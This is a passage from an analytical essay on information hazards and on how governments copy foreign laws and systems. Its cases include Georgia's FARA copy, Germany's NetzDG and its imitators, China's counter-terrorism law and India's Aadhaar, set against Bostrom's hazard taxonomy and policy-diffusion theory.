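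Georgia's ruling party, Georgian Dream, has made closer use of the American text. In March 2023 it backed two foreign-agent bills, one of which its sponsors presented as a translation of FARA, and withdrew them after mass protests. In 2024 it passed a different law, which required organisations that got more than a fifth of their income from abroad to register as serving a foreign power's interests. Opponents called it "the Russian law". Parliament adopted it without waiting for an urgent opinion from the Venice Commission (2024), the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law. JAMnews' *Venice Commission to Georgian Dream* reports that the commission recommended abandoning the scheme and suggested that Georgia could regulate genuine lobbying for foreign countries instead.

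According to the parliament's explanation of its next law, most of the organisations with large foreign grants refused to register. The parliament adopted that law on 1 April 2025, calling it "an exact analogue" of FARA and describing the United States as the best example of how to combat external influence. The Expert Council on NGO Law's *Opinion on the Law of Georgia "Foreign Agents Registration Act"* (2025) shows how literally the law copies FARA. Registrants must disclose contributions connected with any "primary election, convention, or caucus", and the labelling rules mention interstate commerce, although Georgia has no states. The maximum penalties are a fine of 10,000 lari or five years in prison, and FARA's text has the same prison term and a fine of 10,000 dollars.

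The Georgian law may differ from FARA in an important way. The Expert Council, working from an unofficial translation, thought that an organisation could have the necessary link to a foreign principal merely because the principal paid for most of its activities. In FARA, the corresponding words about financing describe an intermediary who gives the agent orders. If the Expert Council read the Georgian law correctly, it can cover an organisation that receives foreign money but no foreign direction, as Russia's law did, though the organisation must still be acting in the donor's interests.

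The Georgian government argues that its critics apply a double standard. In Imedi's *Georgian Parliament Speaker on Venice Commission* (2025), the speaker, Shalva Papuashvili, said that the commission would never dare to accuse the United States of violating the rule of law. He asked how the label could be stigmatising in Georgia if it isn't in the United States. "Are people in America and Georgia of different kinds?" he said. He has a point about the text, because many of the Expert Council's complaints, such as the breadth of "political activities", also apply to FARA's wording, and American critics have said similar things for years.

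The Venice Commission replied to the comparison in an October 2025 opinion quoted in Civil.ge's *Venice Commission Slams Georgia's Foreign Funding Laws, Calls for Repeal, Revision*. It said that the underlying principles, case law and institutions mattered as well as a law's text. It found that Georgia's Anti-Corruption Bureau, which enforces the act, had too much discretion and too little independence. The bureau had already begun inspecting several watchdog groups.

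American enforcement has been much more restrained. The Justice Department's inspector general counted seven criminal cases under FARA between 1966 and 2015. Prosecutions became more common after that, but in February 2025, less than two months before Georgia adopted its copy, the attorney general told prosecutors to bring criminal charges only for conduct resembling traditional espionage. A broad law may do limited harm where officials use it sparingly and courts can correct them, but copying the statute does not reproduce those conditions.

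Papuashvili's question about stigma can also be answered without assuming that people are of different kinds. The Russian organisations told the Strasbourg court that "agent" had been associated with "spy" and "traitor" since Stalin's time, and that 60 per cent of Russians in a 2016 survey had negative associations with "foreign agent". Russia itself had objected to the court's practice of calling a government's representative its "Agent". Georgia shares the Soviet history, so the label may well do more damage there than in the United States.

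Georgian Dream probably would have wanted to control foreign-funded groups even without FARA as an example. It tried to do so in three successive years and switched to another model when one met resistance, as a government looking for a pretext would. But the American example seems to have affected what it enacted. The 2024 law relied on fines, which many organisations chose to risk. The 2025 law threatened them with prison, and the government could point out that the five-year maximum came from FARA.

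## How taxonomies tell the categories apart

The American Foreign Agents Registration Act gave Georgia the wording of a law and an argument for passing it. The Act was a data hazard because its wording was detailed information that Georgian officials could copy. It was also a norm hazard because the argument could weaken an expectation about how governments treat independent organisations.

Bostrom meant his labels to combine, with a mode for how the information travels and an effect for what it damages. Two modes can also operate together. For example, a single report may remind a minister that a system exists and convince the minister that it works.

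### An invented camera network

Suppose a city connects 20,000 street cameras to face-recognition software that can find any resident within minutes. The police need a warrant for each search, and they never abuse the network. Some years later, a foreign government builds a similar network, requires no warrants, and uses it to identify people at protests.

The test for each category is whether the government would have stayed away from the project if it had not got one particular thing from the city and everything else had been the same. If so, that hazard made a difference.

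| Hazard | What the government got from the city | Would it have stayed away... |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The contractor's operating manual | without the manual? |
| Idea | Knowledge that the network works | without knowing that it works? |
| Attention | News reports that kept mentioning the network | without being reminded of it? |
| Template | A police unit whose structure it could imitate | without a unit to imitate? |
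| Signaling | The impression that rich, modern states have such networks | if owning one did nothing for its image? |
| Evocation | A gripping film of the police rescuing a kidnapped child | if it had read a dry account of the rescue? |
| Norm | A respectable example | without being able to cite it? |

Norm hazard is the only entry in the table that describes an effect rather than a way of conveying information. Information about the network has to reach judges, voters or foreign allies in one of the other six ways before it can weaken their resistance.

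The idea and attention tests are easy to confuse because news of a working network usually both shows that such a network can work and draws attention to it. The idea test uses a case in which the city's network is still a plan that everybody is discussing. The attention test uses a case in which a government's engineers have known for years that such a network would work, but its ministers have never considered one.

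The norm test is slightly too narrow. A minister who never mentions the city may still benefit because judges and journalists have grown used to such networks and object less. A more accurate test is whether the government would have held back if nobody who could resist its plan had heard of the city's network.

The tests can also mislead when hazards act together. Suppose the government values a working network at 100 and would spend 40 on building it. Before the city's success, it thinks there is a 0.5 chance that such a network can work at all. If such a network can work, the government gives itself a 0.6 chance of success without the manual and 0.9 with it. It expects to lose 30 from censure if it has no precedent to cite and 10 if it has one. It bears the building cost and the censure even if the network fails.

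| What the government lacks | Expected gain | Does it build? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 90 − 40 − 10 = 40 | Yes |
| Proof that the network works | 45 − 40 − 10 = −5 | No |
| The manual | 60 − 40 − 10 = 10 | Yes |
| A precedent to cite | 90 − 40 − 30 = 20 | Yes |
| The manual and a precedent to cite | 60 − 40 − 30 = −10 | No |
| Any reminder of the network | It never does the sum | No |

The government stays away if it has neither the manual nor the precedent, but testing them one at a time would make both seem harmless. Dividing the blame into percentages also makes little sense, because the government needed both the proof and the reminder, and by this test each is responsible for the whole outcome. If a second city had an identical network, both cities would seem harmless too, because removing either would leave the other to copy.

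Crawford, Adamson and Ladish's 2019 guide to discussing biological risks describes a case from New Zealand that shows how hard the tests are to apply to real events. In 1997 a lethal rabbit virus began to spread through the country. Australia was already using the virus to control rabbits, but the New Zealand government had refused to allow this. The authorities believe farmers smuggled the virus in and released it anyway.

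Australia's programme may have convinced the farmers that the virus worked. The public application may have brought it to their attention. They may also have felt that what was proper for Australian farmers was proper for them, even though their own government disagreed. All three explanations fit the known facts, and only the farmers could say which mattered. Only the data test has a fairly clear answer, because the farmers smuggled a virus and not a set of instructions.

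Governments leave better records than smugglers do. An old feasibility study would suggest that a government already believed the technology could work, cabinet minutes might show when ministers first discussed it, and a court filing shows which precedents the government's lawyers cited. But a government can cite a precedent that did not influence its decision, so the filing alone would not settle the norm test.

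### Border cases

Template hazard and role model hazard both involve imitation, but template hazard is a mode and role model hazard is an effect. Bostrom thinks a bad example can corrupt even people who know it is bad and would rather not follow it, through "a kind of social osmosis". A government that carefully studies and reproduces the city's surveillance unit has used a template, but the city hasn't corrupted that government. A police force that begins with modest aims and gradually picks up the habits of a more intrusive partner is closer to a role model hazard.

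Bostrom's main example of role model hazard is imitative suicide, called the Werther effect after a novel by Goethe that preceded a wave of suicides among young men in the 1770s. He cites three studies, from 1982, 1992 and 1996, as evidence of a link between media reports of high-profile suicides and later ones, but doesn't estimate its size. Idea hazard doesn't explain the effect, because nobody learns from such a report that suicide is possible. Attention is a more plausible rival explanation, since a prominent report keeps the subject in readers' minds. Attention alone should affect everyone who saw the report about equally, while imitation should have a stronger effect on those who resembled or admired the person who died. A link between the number of reports and the number of deaths would fit either explanation.

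Enemy hazard covers only threats "to us", so whether the term applies depends on who is harmed. Bostrom suggests that the United States might have reason not to pursue electromagnetic pulse weapons, which disable electronics, because it relies on electronics more than its enemies do. Face recognition could create a similar problem for a country that sends many intelligence officers abroad under false names, because rivals could use it to identify them at every border. If a rival copies the city's network for that purpose, the copying is an enemy hazard for the first builder's country, but it isn't one if the rival uses its copy only against its own dissidents, because the first builder's country is then no less safe.

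Bostrom writes that military secrets may leak to an enemy in the form of "ideas, attention, or templates". Enemy hazard, like norm hazard, can therefore combine with any of these modes.

Development hazard covers harm from progress in general, whoever the rivals are. Bostrom includes "ubiquitous surveillance systems" and face-recognition software among the technologies that might, in the worst case, make permanent totalitarianism possible, so the research behind the city's network already fits his typology. The network is a development hazard if the danger would remain after a particular rival disappeared, as it would if dozens of governments might abuse such a network. If the first builder worries about only one hostile neighbour, enemy hazard fits better. Bostrom admits that the line between the two is "somewhat vague" and that some technologies pose both risks.

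Development hazard is too broad a category to explain copying, because it covers both a laboratory that improves face recognition in small steps and a city that shows what the finished product can do. The city's precedent has an effect beyond that of the technology only if a second government would have behaved differently had the same software been on sale but no city been using it.

### What later classifications keep

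Scientists and engineers who had to decide what to publish have since built simpler schemes. The most compact is in *Reducing Malicious Use of Synthetic Media Research* (Ovadya and Whittlestone, 2019), a paper on artificial voices, faces and video. The scheme sorts hazards largely by what a malicious person still lacks.

A product hazard is finished software that someone with few skills, or only a mild wish to do harm, can use immediately. A data hazard is detail, such as code, that helps someone who has some technical ability but lacks first-rate researchers. An attention hazard alerts people who may not have realised that a new technology could serve their purposes. The taxonomy's example is the idea that criminals could use a cloned voice to trick people into handing over money or passwords. Bostrom would probably call that an idea hazard too, so the taxonomy in effect merges idea hazards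 and attention hazards.

Unlike Bostrom, Ovadya and Whittlestone also set out the steps from a capability to lasting harm. The first is awareness, in which someone must notice the capability and often persuade a superior to pay for it. Deployment comes next, and its difficulty depends on whether the users can hire the right people, reproduce the technology, remove its safeguards and fit it into what they already do. Sustained use follows only if they believe the results justify the expense.

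The foreign government in the camera example would follow the same path. An interior minister hears of the network and has to convince the treasury to fund it. The contractor's software may require a warrant number before each search, and engineers must find a way around that requirement. A police force that already watches street cameras can easily adopt the network. Then the government decides whether to keep it. Ovadya and Whittlestone think that people who can't tell whether a capability is helping them may stop investing in it. That is plausible for fraudsters, who notice when the money stops, but a ministry might keep a useless network for decades because nobody measures what it does.

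They also warn against taking comfort from the absence of harm so far. Researchers had been able to alter facial expressions in live video since 2016, using a technique called Face2Face, but by 2019 nobody had turned it into an easy-to-use product. Such a product would have made misuse much more likely, even though the idea was already public. They call this an access ratchet, because access to a technology generally can't be taken back once it has spread.

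*Information Hazards in Biotechnology* keeps Bostrom's definition but drops his categories. It focuses on who might misuse information and how much the information adds to what they could find out themselves. If the likely adversaries are few and capable, they probably know the easy discoveries already, so sharing those discoveries does little harm. Sharing is riskier when the adversaries are numerous and unskilled, because most of them may never make even an easy discovery on their own. By this reasoning, the city's network would reveal little to a major power with its own engineers but more to a hundred provincial police chiefs.

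Crawford and colleagues classify hazards by whether the information is a concept or the details of how to carry it out, and by whether the person who receives it is malicious or merely careless. Concepts and details correspond closely to idea hazard and data hazard. The careless recipient is a useful addition because Bostrom's examples of idea hazard are mostly about weapons. A well-meaning mayor could copy the city's cameras without noticing that the warrants made them tolerable.

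They decided against a separate category for attention hazard because they thought their four combinations already covered part of it and the rest was too abstract for a practical guide. They do describe a risk that works in the opposite direction, idea inoculation, in which a bad version of a good idea can lead people to dismiss the good version when it arrives. For example, if the city's network had failed embarrassingly, it might have put other governments off for years.

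*Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability*, a later paper, has no separate name for idea hazard but relies on the concept in its advice. It advises against turning a theoretical weakness into a working demonstration, partly because the demonstration "may compound information hazards". Convergence Analysis explains data, idea, attention and spoiler hazards in Bostrom's words and proposes no alternative list.

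| Scheme | Idea hazard | Attention hazard | Norm hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | Separate mode | Separate mode | Separate effect |
| Ovadya and Whittlestone | Merged into attention hazard | Kept | Absent |
| *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* | No category | No category | Absent |
| Crawford and colleagues | Kept, as concepts | Mentioned, but no category | Absent |

None of the later schemes includes a category for norm hazards. The omission makes sense if the concern is terrorists or fraudsters, who don't need a respectable example and would ignore censure, but less sense if it is careless people, who often care what others think.

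Both practical guides contain cases that look like norm hazards. Crawford and colleagues describe an amateur biologist who injected himself with an agent meant to increase muscle growth. They think this probably spurred others to take similar risks, and the head of a biotechnology company later injected himself with an untested herpes treatment. They classify the case as one of technical details reaching careless people. But the two men used different treatments, so the technical details of the amateur's injection would have been of little use to the executive. The amateur's example may have made self-experimentation seem more acceptable.

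Ovadya and Whittlestone point out that artificial video can do harm merely by existing, because people can then dismiss genuine evidence as fake. Allegations of faked video helped justify a coup in Gabon and clear a cabinet minister in Malaysia. The public had correctly learned that convincing fakes were possible, and a useful shared expectation about video became weaker. This closely fits Bostrom's definition of norm hazard, but Ovadya and Whittlestone treat it as an unintended consequence outside their three types.

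### A narrower meaning in AI research

Much AI research now uses "information hazard" in a different sense. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues at DeepMind, 2021) makes it one of six areas of risk. The paper quotes Bostrom's definition and begins with fairly broad examples, such as a model that tells someone how to cover up a crime, but the risks it goes on to analyse are much narrower. A language model may leak private information from its training data, correctly infer private facts, or reveal other sensitive material such as trade secrets. In one case, a South Korean chatbot called Lee Luda disclosed names, addresses and bank account numbers. The paper puts fraud, weapons and illegitimate surveillance in a separate area for malicious uses.

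A leaked address is a data hazard in Bostrom's sense, so this usage narrows his term without contradicting it. But it leaves out nearly everything that matters about a precedent. For a government database, it would cover a leak of its records but not a foreign government building a similar database.

Taxonomies from 2025 and 2026 only partly follow this usage. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, apply the term to systems that predict private or safety-critical information. Kasirzadeh was also one of Weidinger's co-authors, which may help explain the continuity. *Assessing Visual Privacy Risks in Multimodal AI* (2025) likewise describes Weidinger's category as being about models that leak accurate information.

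Other taxonomies cover information hazards under different names. Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2024), in *The AI Risk Repository*, began with a 2022 version of Weidinger's six areas and revised them to accommodate risks from other taxonomies. By March 2025 they had collected 1,612 risks from 65 documents. Their final list has no category called "information hazards" and puts leaks of personal data in the "Privacy & security" domain. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026) puts such leaks under "Privacy and Confidentiality". These names are clearer for readers who have never heard of Bostrom. Even Weidinger's 2022 label is uncertain, since *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025) gives it as "information and safety".

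In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) use "information hazards" for misinformation and factual errors by AI systems, whereas Bostrom restricted the term to true information. They report that information hazards were among the main safety topics at leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025. A reader using Bostrom's definition would wrongly take this to mean that researchers were studying the dangers of true information.

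The word "hazard" can also mean different things in different taxonomies. In *AILuminate* (2025), a benchmark for testing AI systems, a hazard is a type of harmful content in a system's answers. The benchmark's hazard taxonomy "was not developed for assessing the risk of actual harm", which is what Bostrom means by a hazard.

*The AI Risk Repository* also has no category for norm hazards. The closest is probably competitive dynamics, which covers developers who race each other and release unsafe systems, and accounts for about 1 per cent of the risks in the collection. But a norm hazard would require some change in what people expect or accept, and a developer in a race may release an unsafe system because it fears losing, while still believing that doing so is wrong.

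### Whether the overlap matters

A critic could reasonably say that categories that overlap so often are not very useful. The camera network fits at least seven of them. Crawford and colleagues dropped attention hazard partly for this reason, which makes their guide easier to apply.

Some of the overlap comes from reading two lists as one. Slattery and colleagues had a similar problem classifying AI risks, because some authors classified causes and others harms. They solved it with two intersecting taxonomies, much as Bostrom had done. Their domains of harm still overlapped. AI-written disinformation, for example, could count as misinformation or as malicious use, so they filed each such risk under the single most relevant heading. That makes a database easier to search, but the same rule would be a mistake for precedents, because filing the camera network only as an idea hazard would leave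 it out of a count of norm hazards.

The best defence of the categories is that they call for different remedies. In 2013 the discoverers of an apparently new form of botulinum toxin published their finding but withheld its genetic sequence, which reduced the data hazard but did not hide the toxin's existence. Ovadya and Whittlestone add that the remedies can conflict. Saying little to journalists about voice cloning may keep criminals from thinking of it, but telephone companies may not make it harder to fake a caller's number until the public is worried.

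Protecting a norm can create an attention hazard. According to *Information Hazards in Biotechnology*, when governments publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva Protocol, Japan inferred that Western powers thought such weapons were useful. This helped inspire the programme whose weapons Japan used in the Second World War. Someone assessing the treaty would have needed to consider both the norm and the attention it drew, to notice this risk without opposing a valuable treaty because of it.

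Separate names also make vague warnings easier to challenge. Crawford and colleagues complain that people end discussions by saying "Info hazard!" and then refusing to give their reasons, because the reasons might themselves be dangerous. Someone who has to say "attention hazard" reveals almost nothing more, but others can then ask who the speaker thinks has not already noticed the subject.

Some of these distinctions are more useful than others. A city that is about to announce the first camera network of its kind gains little from separating idea hazard from attention hazard, since one announcement creates both and delaying it would postpone both. The distinction becomes useful once every interested government knows that the network works, because further publicity can't add to the idea hazard but can still bring the network back to a minister's attention. Norm hazard is worth separating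 from the start because it depends on how different people react. The city may be unable to hide its success from a foreign interior ministry, but it may still be able to tell that country's judges why it would never run the cameras without warrants.

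## Surveillance, identity and censorship systems that governments copied

Germany's Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG) is one of the best-documented cases of harsher governments using a democracy's system as an example. It made social networks set up complaint forms, hire reviewers and remove illegal posts by fixed deadlines. Twelve days after the German parliament passed it, and before the system had begun to operate, Russian legislators introduced a bill that cited it.

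### What the German law required

The German government turned to legislation after being disappointed by voluntary promises from Facebook and other companies. The Bundestag approved the *Gesetz zur Verbesserung der Rechtsdurchsetzung in sozialen Netzwerken* (2017) on 30 June 2017. The law applied to commercial social networks with at least two million registered users in Germany. They had to remove "manifestly unlawful" posts within 24 hours of a complaint and other unlawful posts generally within seven days. Networks that received more than 100 complaints a year also had to publish a report every six months. The maximum fine was €5 million for a responsible individual and €50 million for a company.

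The Future of Free Speech (2023) points out that the law created no new speech crimes. It covered only posts that already broke one of 22 provisions of the criminal code, though these included insult and defamation as well as threats of violence.

The law also had several safeguards. A network could take longer than seven days if a post's legality depended on whether a factual claim was true, and it could refer a hard case to an independent review body. It had to give its reasons to both the complainant and the post's author. Networks could be fined for failures of procedure, such as having no proper complaints system, but not for a single wrong decision. Officials who wanted to base a fine on the illegality of particular posts were supposed to get a court ruling first, and that ruling bound them.

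In February 2018, Human Rights Watch called for Germany to reverse its NetzDG law, arguing that companies facing short deadlines and large fines would delete lawful posts, and that the people who wrote them had no right of appeal. Germany added an appeal procedure in October 2021 (Etteldorf, 2021, *October entry into force for NetzDG appeal procedure*).

The direct effects in Germany seem to have been fairly small. In the first half of 2019, Facebook received complaints under the law about 1,050 items and removed 349 of them. YouTube received complaints about 304,000 items or so and removed less than a quarter. EFF (2020), an American digital-rights group and critic of the law, thought the law had led to the removal of innocuous posts, but fewer than people had feared.

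The indirect effects are harder to measure, because networks delete far more under their own rules than under national laws. Facebook removed 2.5 million items of hate speech worldwide in the first quarter of 2018 and 9.6 million in the first quarter of 2020. Better software for finding such posts contributed to the increase, and German pressure may have too.

### The Russian bill

Some critics worried about imitation from the start. *Russia Does A 'Copy/Paste' Of Germany's New 'Hate Speech' Online Censorship Law* (2017), published on the American technology blog Techdirt, recalls the blog's warning a few weeks earlier that authoritarian governments would claim to be doing "the exact same thing as supposedly democratic nations like Germany". Human Rights Watch later called the German law "a dangerous precedent for other governments looking to restrict speech online". By then Russia, Singapore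 and the Philippines had all cited it as a good example.

On 12 July 2017, members of the ruling party, United Russia, submitted their proposals to the Russian parliament. The Moscow Times (2017) reported that they said in an explanatory note that they were following Germany's example. One of them, Sergei Boyarsky, said the proposals targeted social media companies and not individual users, which was also true of the German law.

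The Russian draft had the same threshold of two million users and the same 24-hour deadline as the German law. Its maximum fines were also 5 million for individuals and 50 million for companies, but in roubles instead of euros. Meduza's *Russian lawmakers want to force social networks to delete all illegal content* gives the German maximum as $57 million, while the Russian one was worth about $890,000. Andrei Isayev, a senior United Russia deputy, told reporters that "the fines are high," according to Interfax's *United Russia on Wednesday submits to State Duma bill on multi-million fines* (2017). The matching figures are better evidence of copying than the explanatory note, because a government can cite a law it has hardly looked at but is unlikely to choose the same four numbers by chance.

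The draft differed in scope. It covered war propaganda, incitement to hatred and defamation, as well as information spread in violation of administrative law, a much broader category than a list of crimes.

In March 2019 President Putin signed two further laws, which punished "unreliable information" and "blatant disrespect" for the authorities online. Kremlin representatives told critics that false news "is regulated fairly harshly in many countries of the world including Europe", and that Russia therefore had to regulate it too. This was an example of the is-ought heuristic, and the reference to Europe made the precedent seem more reputable.

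### Thirteen countries, then twenty-five

The Danish think tank Justitia tried to count the countries that had imitated the German law. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (Mchangama and Fiss, 2019) found that 13 countries, as well as the European Union, had adopted or proposed broadly similar rules. Nine of the 13 had referred to the German law. A second report under the same title (Mchangama and Alkiviadou, 2020) added Egypt and 11 other countries, for a total of 25.

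| Countries | Referred to the German law | Indirect link | No direct link found |
|---|---|---|---|
| First 13 | 9: Belarus, France, Honduras, Malaysia, Philippines, Russia, Singapore, United Kingdom, Venezuela | None recorded | 4: Australia, India, Kenya, Vietnam |
| Egypt | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 11 added in 2020 | 4: Austria, Brazil, Kyrgyzstan, Turkey | 2: Cambodia, Nigeria | 5: Ethiopia, Indonesia, Mali, Morocco, Pakistan |
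| All 25 | 13 | 2 | 10 |

Other writers have repeated the totals without the breakdown. In *Militant Moralism*, for example, Donaldson (2024) says that at least 13 countries outside the EU modelled legislation on NetzDG. But Justitia's 13 included two countries then in the EU, France and the United Kingdom, and four that had not mentioned the German law.

The 2020 additions are weaker evidence than the first group. For five of the 11, Mchangama and Alkiviadou found only a resemblance in theme and content. The indirect links through Singapore are also weak. Nigeria and Cambodia had studied Singapore's law on online falsehoods, and a Singaporean government paper had mentioned NetzDG along with other countries' laws. Critics accused the senator behind the Nigerian bill of plagiarising Singapore's law, and the titles are nearly identical. But the rules about false statements that Nigeria took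 from Singapore had not come from Germany. Cambodia had set up the working group for its law in 2010, seven years before NetzDG existed.

Even an explicit reference to Germany's law, NetzDG, can mean several things. A Brazilian senator called a draft "clearly inspired by the German legislation", and the Brazilian bill used the same threshold of two million users, but the version the Senate approved did not require networks to delete posts. Austria's bill didn't mention NetzDG, but the government told the European Commission that it wanted to act quickly "based on the experience of the German and French initiatives". Kyrgyzstan's government named Germany, France and the United Kingdom together in a briefing.

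Not all 25 cases were working systems of censorship. Mchangama and Fiss recorded only seven of their 13 as in force. By the time of the second report, France's Constitutional Council had struck down much of the French law, Malaysia had repealed its own, and Kyrgyzstan's president had sent a bill back to parliament for review.

### What the imitators said and what they left out

In 2018, a Malaysian minister defended a law against false news by saying that "Germany has implemented its own anti-fake news law". This was at best half true. German officials presented that law, NetzDG, as a measure against false news, but it covered false statements only if they were already crimes, such as defamation. Malaysia's law made false news an offence in itself and defined it broadly enough to include opinions.

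Before Venezuela's pro-government constituent assembly adopted a law against hatred on 8 November 2017, a vice-president of the assembly, Elvis Amoroso, said the German rules "have had positive results". Germany's NetzDG had come into force five weeks before the Venezuelan law was adopted and gave companies three months to set up their complaints procedures, so there were no results to examine.

Turkey passed its law in July 2020, after allegedly insulting tweets about President Erdoğan's daughter and son-in-law. A government spokesperson called Germany "our starting point" for every part of the law. Turkish lawmakers also cited France's initiative as a good example, according to EFF. France's Constitutional Council had struck down the main parts of the French law in June, partly because it let companies decide what was illegal without a judge's involvement. A government using foreign laws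 as a guide, and not merely as a pretext, would have had reason to reconsider after that ruling.

| Law | Deadline | What it covered | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, 2017 | 24 hours if manifestly unlawful, otherwise usually seven days | Posts that broke 22 existing criminal provisions | Fines of up to €50 million for failures of procedure |
| Russia, 2017 draft | 24 hours | Hatred, war propaganda, defamation, and breaches of administrative or criminal law | Fines of up to 50 million roubles |
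| Venezuela, 2017 | Six hours after posting | War propaganda and any kind of hatred | High fines for networks, and 10 to 20 years in prison for users who promote hatred |
| Turkey, 2020 | 48 hours | Among other things, violations of privacy and "personal rights" | Fines of up to $1.5 million, and connections up to 90 per cent slower for networks that refuse to appoint a local representative |

The imitators mostly kept the deadlines and penalties. The German safeguards were harder to reproduce because several depended on courts that could rule against the government. A Turkish or Venezuelan version of the rule about prior court rulings would have protected few people if judges obeyed the government.

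### What became of the German law

Germany at first extended its system. In June 2020 parliament voted to also require networks to send some criminal posts to the federal police, with data identifying the users. Google and Meta challenged the amended law, and in March 2022 a court in Cologne found parts of it inapplicable because they conflicted with European law, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Ruling on legal challenges against content moderation requirements in amended NetzDG*.

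Austria's copy led to a ruling that also called the German original into question. In November 2023 the European Court of Justice ruled that Austria could not impose general duties on a whole category of online services based in other member states. *Zu den rechtlichen Möglichkeiten in Deutschland, Zugangsbeschränkungen zu großen sozialen Netzwerken einzurichten* (Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, 2024), a briefing from the German parliament's research service, explains that NetzDG raised the same problem, since most of the big networks have their European headquarters in Ireland.

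The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, removed the conflict by replacing the German rules. The Federal Office of Justice's *Enforcement of the Law in Social Networks* records that Germany repealed large parts of NetzDG in May 2024. The main remaining duty is that networks based outside the EU must name someone in Germany to receive court documents. In *Mixed feelings* (2024), the victims' organisation HateAid welcomed the protection for users in countries that had no such law, but thought German users had lost some of theirs.

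The repeal did not change the laws in other countries. Turkey made its rules harsher in 2022 by introducing prison sentences of up to three years for spreading false information. A minister who wants a democratic precedent can now cite the Digital Services Act, which covers 27 countries but has no fixed 24-hour deadline.

### China's counter-terrorism law

In December 2015 China passed a counter-terrorism law that requires telecommunications and internet companies to help the police and security services, including by decrypting messages. Li Shouwei, a legislative official, defended this clause at a press conference. According to Xinhua's *Provisions of China's counterterrorism bill inspired by foreign laws* (2015), he said that China had studied American and European laws while drafting, and that the clause "reflects lessons China has learnt from other countries" and was "basically the same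 as what other major countries in the world do".

Li's first statement is about inspiration and his second is a justification, so they need different evidence. The drafting files might show whether anyone in Beijing had used an American statute. Whether the clause was basically the same depends on what the laws say and who controls the police.

The wording of the laws gave his argument some support. A 1994 American law requires telephone companies to build networks that the police can tap with legal authority, and since 2007 the British authorities have had the power to demand decryption keys. But the American law requires a company to decrypt a message only if it supplied the encryption and has the means to undo it. Unlike Chinese companies, American and British companies can also challenge an order before judges who are independent of the government.

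Li was answering foreign criticism, so he had a reason to exaggerate how much China had borrowed. President Obama had raised the law with President Xi. Foreign objections may have had some effect, because Blanchard (2015), in *China passes controversial counter-terrorism law*, reports that the final text omitted two parts of the early plans, a duty to install security "backdoors" and a duty to keep users' data in China. A government that makes such concessions cares to some extent about censure, and the claim to be doing what others do could then be worth making. (The same law forbids the media to report details of terrorist attacks that might lead to imitation.)

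### Aadhaar and the British digital identity plan

Democracies also copy systems from each other, sometimes from poorer countries. Since 2010, India's Aadhaar system has issued residents a 12-digit number linked to a photograph, fingerprints and iris scans. More than 1.3 billion people have one. In September 2025 the British government announced a digital identity that people would keep on their phones and would need to prove their right to work. The government listed India among its examples, with Estonia, Denmark and Australia, and cited Indian savings of about $10 billion a year from reduced welfare fraud and waste. In October the prime minister, Keir Starmer, praised Aadhaar on a visit to Mumbai, where he met Nandan Nilekani, the software entrepreneur who had led its creation.

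Supporters of Aadhaar say that it gave hundreds of millions of people their first reliable proof of identity, which gave them access to bank accounts and benefits. Critics say that it makes surveillance easier and cuts off people whose fingerprints the machines can't read. In 2018, India's Supreme Court upheld its use for welfare and tax but stopped private companies from demanding people's Aadhaar numbers.

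The savings are disputed. *Identity Verification Standards in Welfare Programs* (Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar, 2020) studied a randomised trial in Jharkhand that covered 15 million recipients of subsidised food. Requiring fingerprint checks did not by itself reduce the amount that went missing, but it cut benefits by 10 per cent for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. A later reform that used the records of these checks coincided with large reductions in losses and significant cuts in what genuine recipients received.

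A British minister who read only about the savings could therefore copy India's system without knowing its drawbacks. The British government planned a narrower system that would include a name, date of birth, nationality or residency status and photograph, but would not collect fingerprints or iris scans. This is roughly what one would hope for from a government learning from a foreign example, although it may also have known that British voters would not accept the Indian version.

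British opponents objected mainly that people would have to show the new ID in more and more situations. Nearly three million people signed a petition against the plan. In January 2026 the government dropped the requirement that workers hold the ID. Employers would still have to check digitally that people were allowed to work in Britain, but they could accept other documents, such as a passport with a chip.

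Britain probably didn't get the idea from Aadhaar, since its parliament passed a law for identity cards and a national register in 2006, three years before India set up the agency that runs Aadhaar. A new government abolished the British scheme in 2010. India later provided evidence that a very large country could run such a system, and gave ministers a success story. India will have caused little of any harm the current British plan does, but it deserves some of the credit if the plan makes public services easier to use.

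### How one government's policy reaches another

Political scientists call the spread of a policy "diffusion" when one government's choice changes the chance that another will make the same choice. They usually distinguish four ways this happens.

In **learning**, a government studies what happened elsewhere and updates its view of what works. Idea hazards usually work this way, since the foreign system changes an estimate of feasibility or value. In **emulation**, a government copies another because of who it is, with little interest in the results. A norm hazard can work this way, if a respected country's choice makes a policy seem proper. In **competition**, a government acts because it would otherwise lose something to another's policy, such as investment or military advantage. **Coercion** covers pressure from outside, including conditions on a loan or a binding treaty. It needs no precedent,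 because the government would have to comply even if nobody had tried the policy before.

Each route should produce a different pattern of copying. A government that learns from others would wait for results and copy successes more than failures. One that emulates would follow prestigious or similar countries whether or not their policies worked. Competition would have the most effect between close rivals, and coercion would spread policies that serve whoever has the power to impose them.

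Shipan and Volden (2008), in *The Mechanisms of Policy Diffusion*, used such differences to study smoking restrictions in the 675 largest American cities between 1975 and 2000. They found evidence of all four routes. Emulation, which they called imitation, faded sooner than the others, and larger cities were better at learning and less likely to imitate. If states behave like cities, a small country with few experts should be more likely to copy a prestigious system without examining it.

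The early imitators of NetzDG copied a plan and cannot have learned from its results, because the Philippine bill of June 2017 and the Russian bill of July both came before the German system began to work. Emulation is a better explanation than learning, especially where ministers named Germany and ignored how the law operated. Competition doesn't seem important, and nobody forced Russia or Turkey to act. Within the EU, however, coercion eventually replaced copying, because the Digital Services Act binds every member state whether or not its government favours the German approach.

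A law can also make censorship easier for other governments without changing their views. Daphne Keller, a legal scholar at Stanford whom Mchangama and Fiss quote, warned that once networks have built tools for filtering speech, other governments will want to use them. Germany required the networks to hire reviewers and build complaint systems, which made it easier for them to comply with the next government's demands. But smaller markets still have less power over the networks. When Pakistan proposed a 24-hour deadline in 2020, technology companies threatened to leave the country, and the government promised to consult and review the rules.

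### Separating a copy from a shared cause

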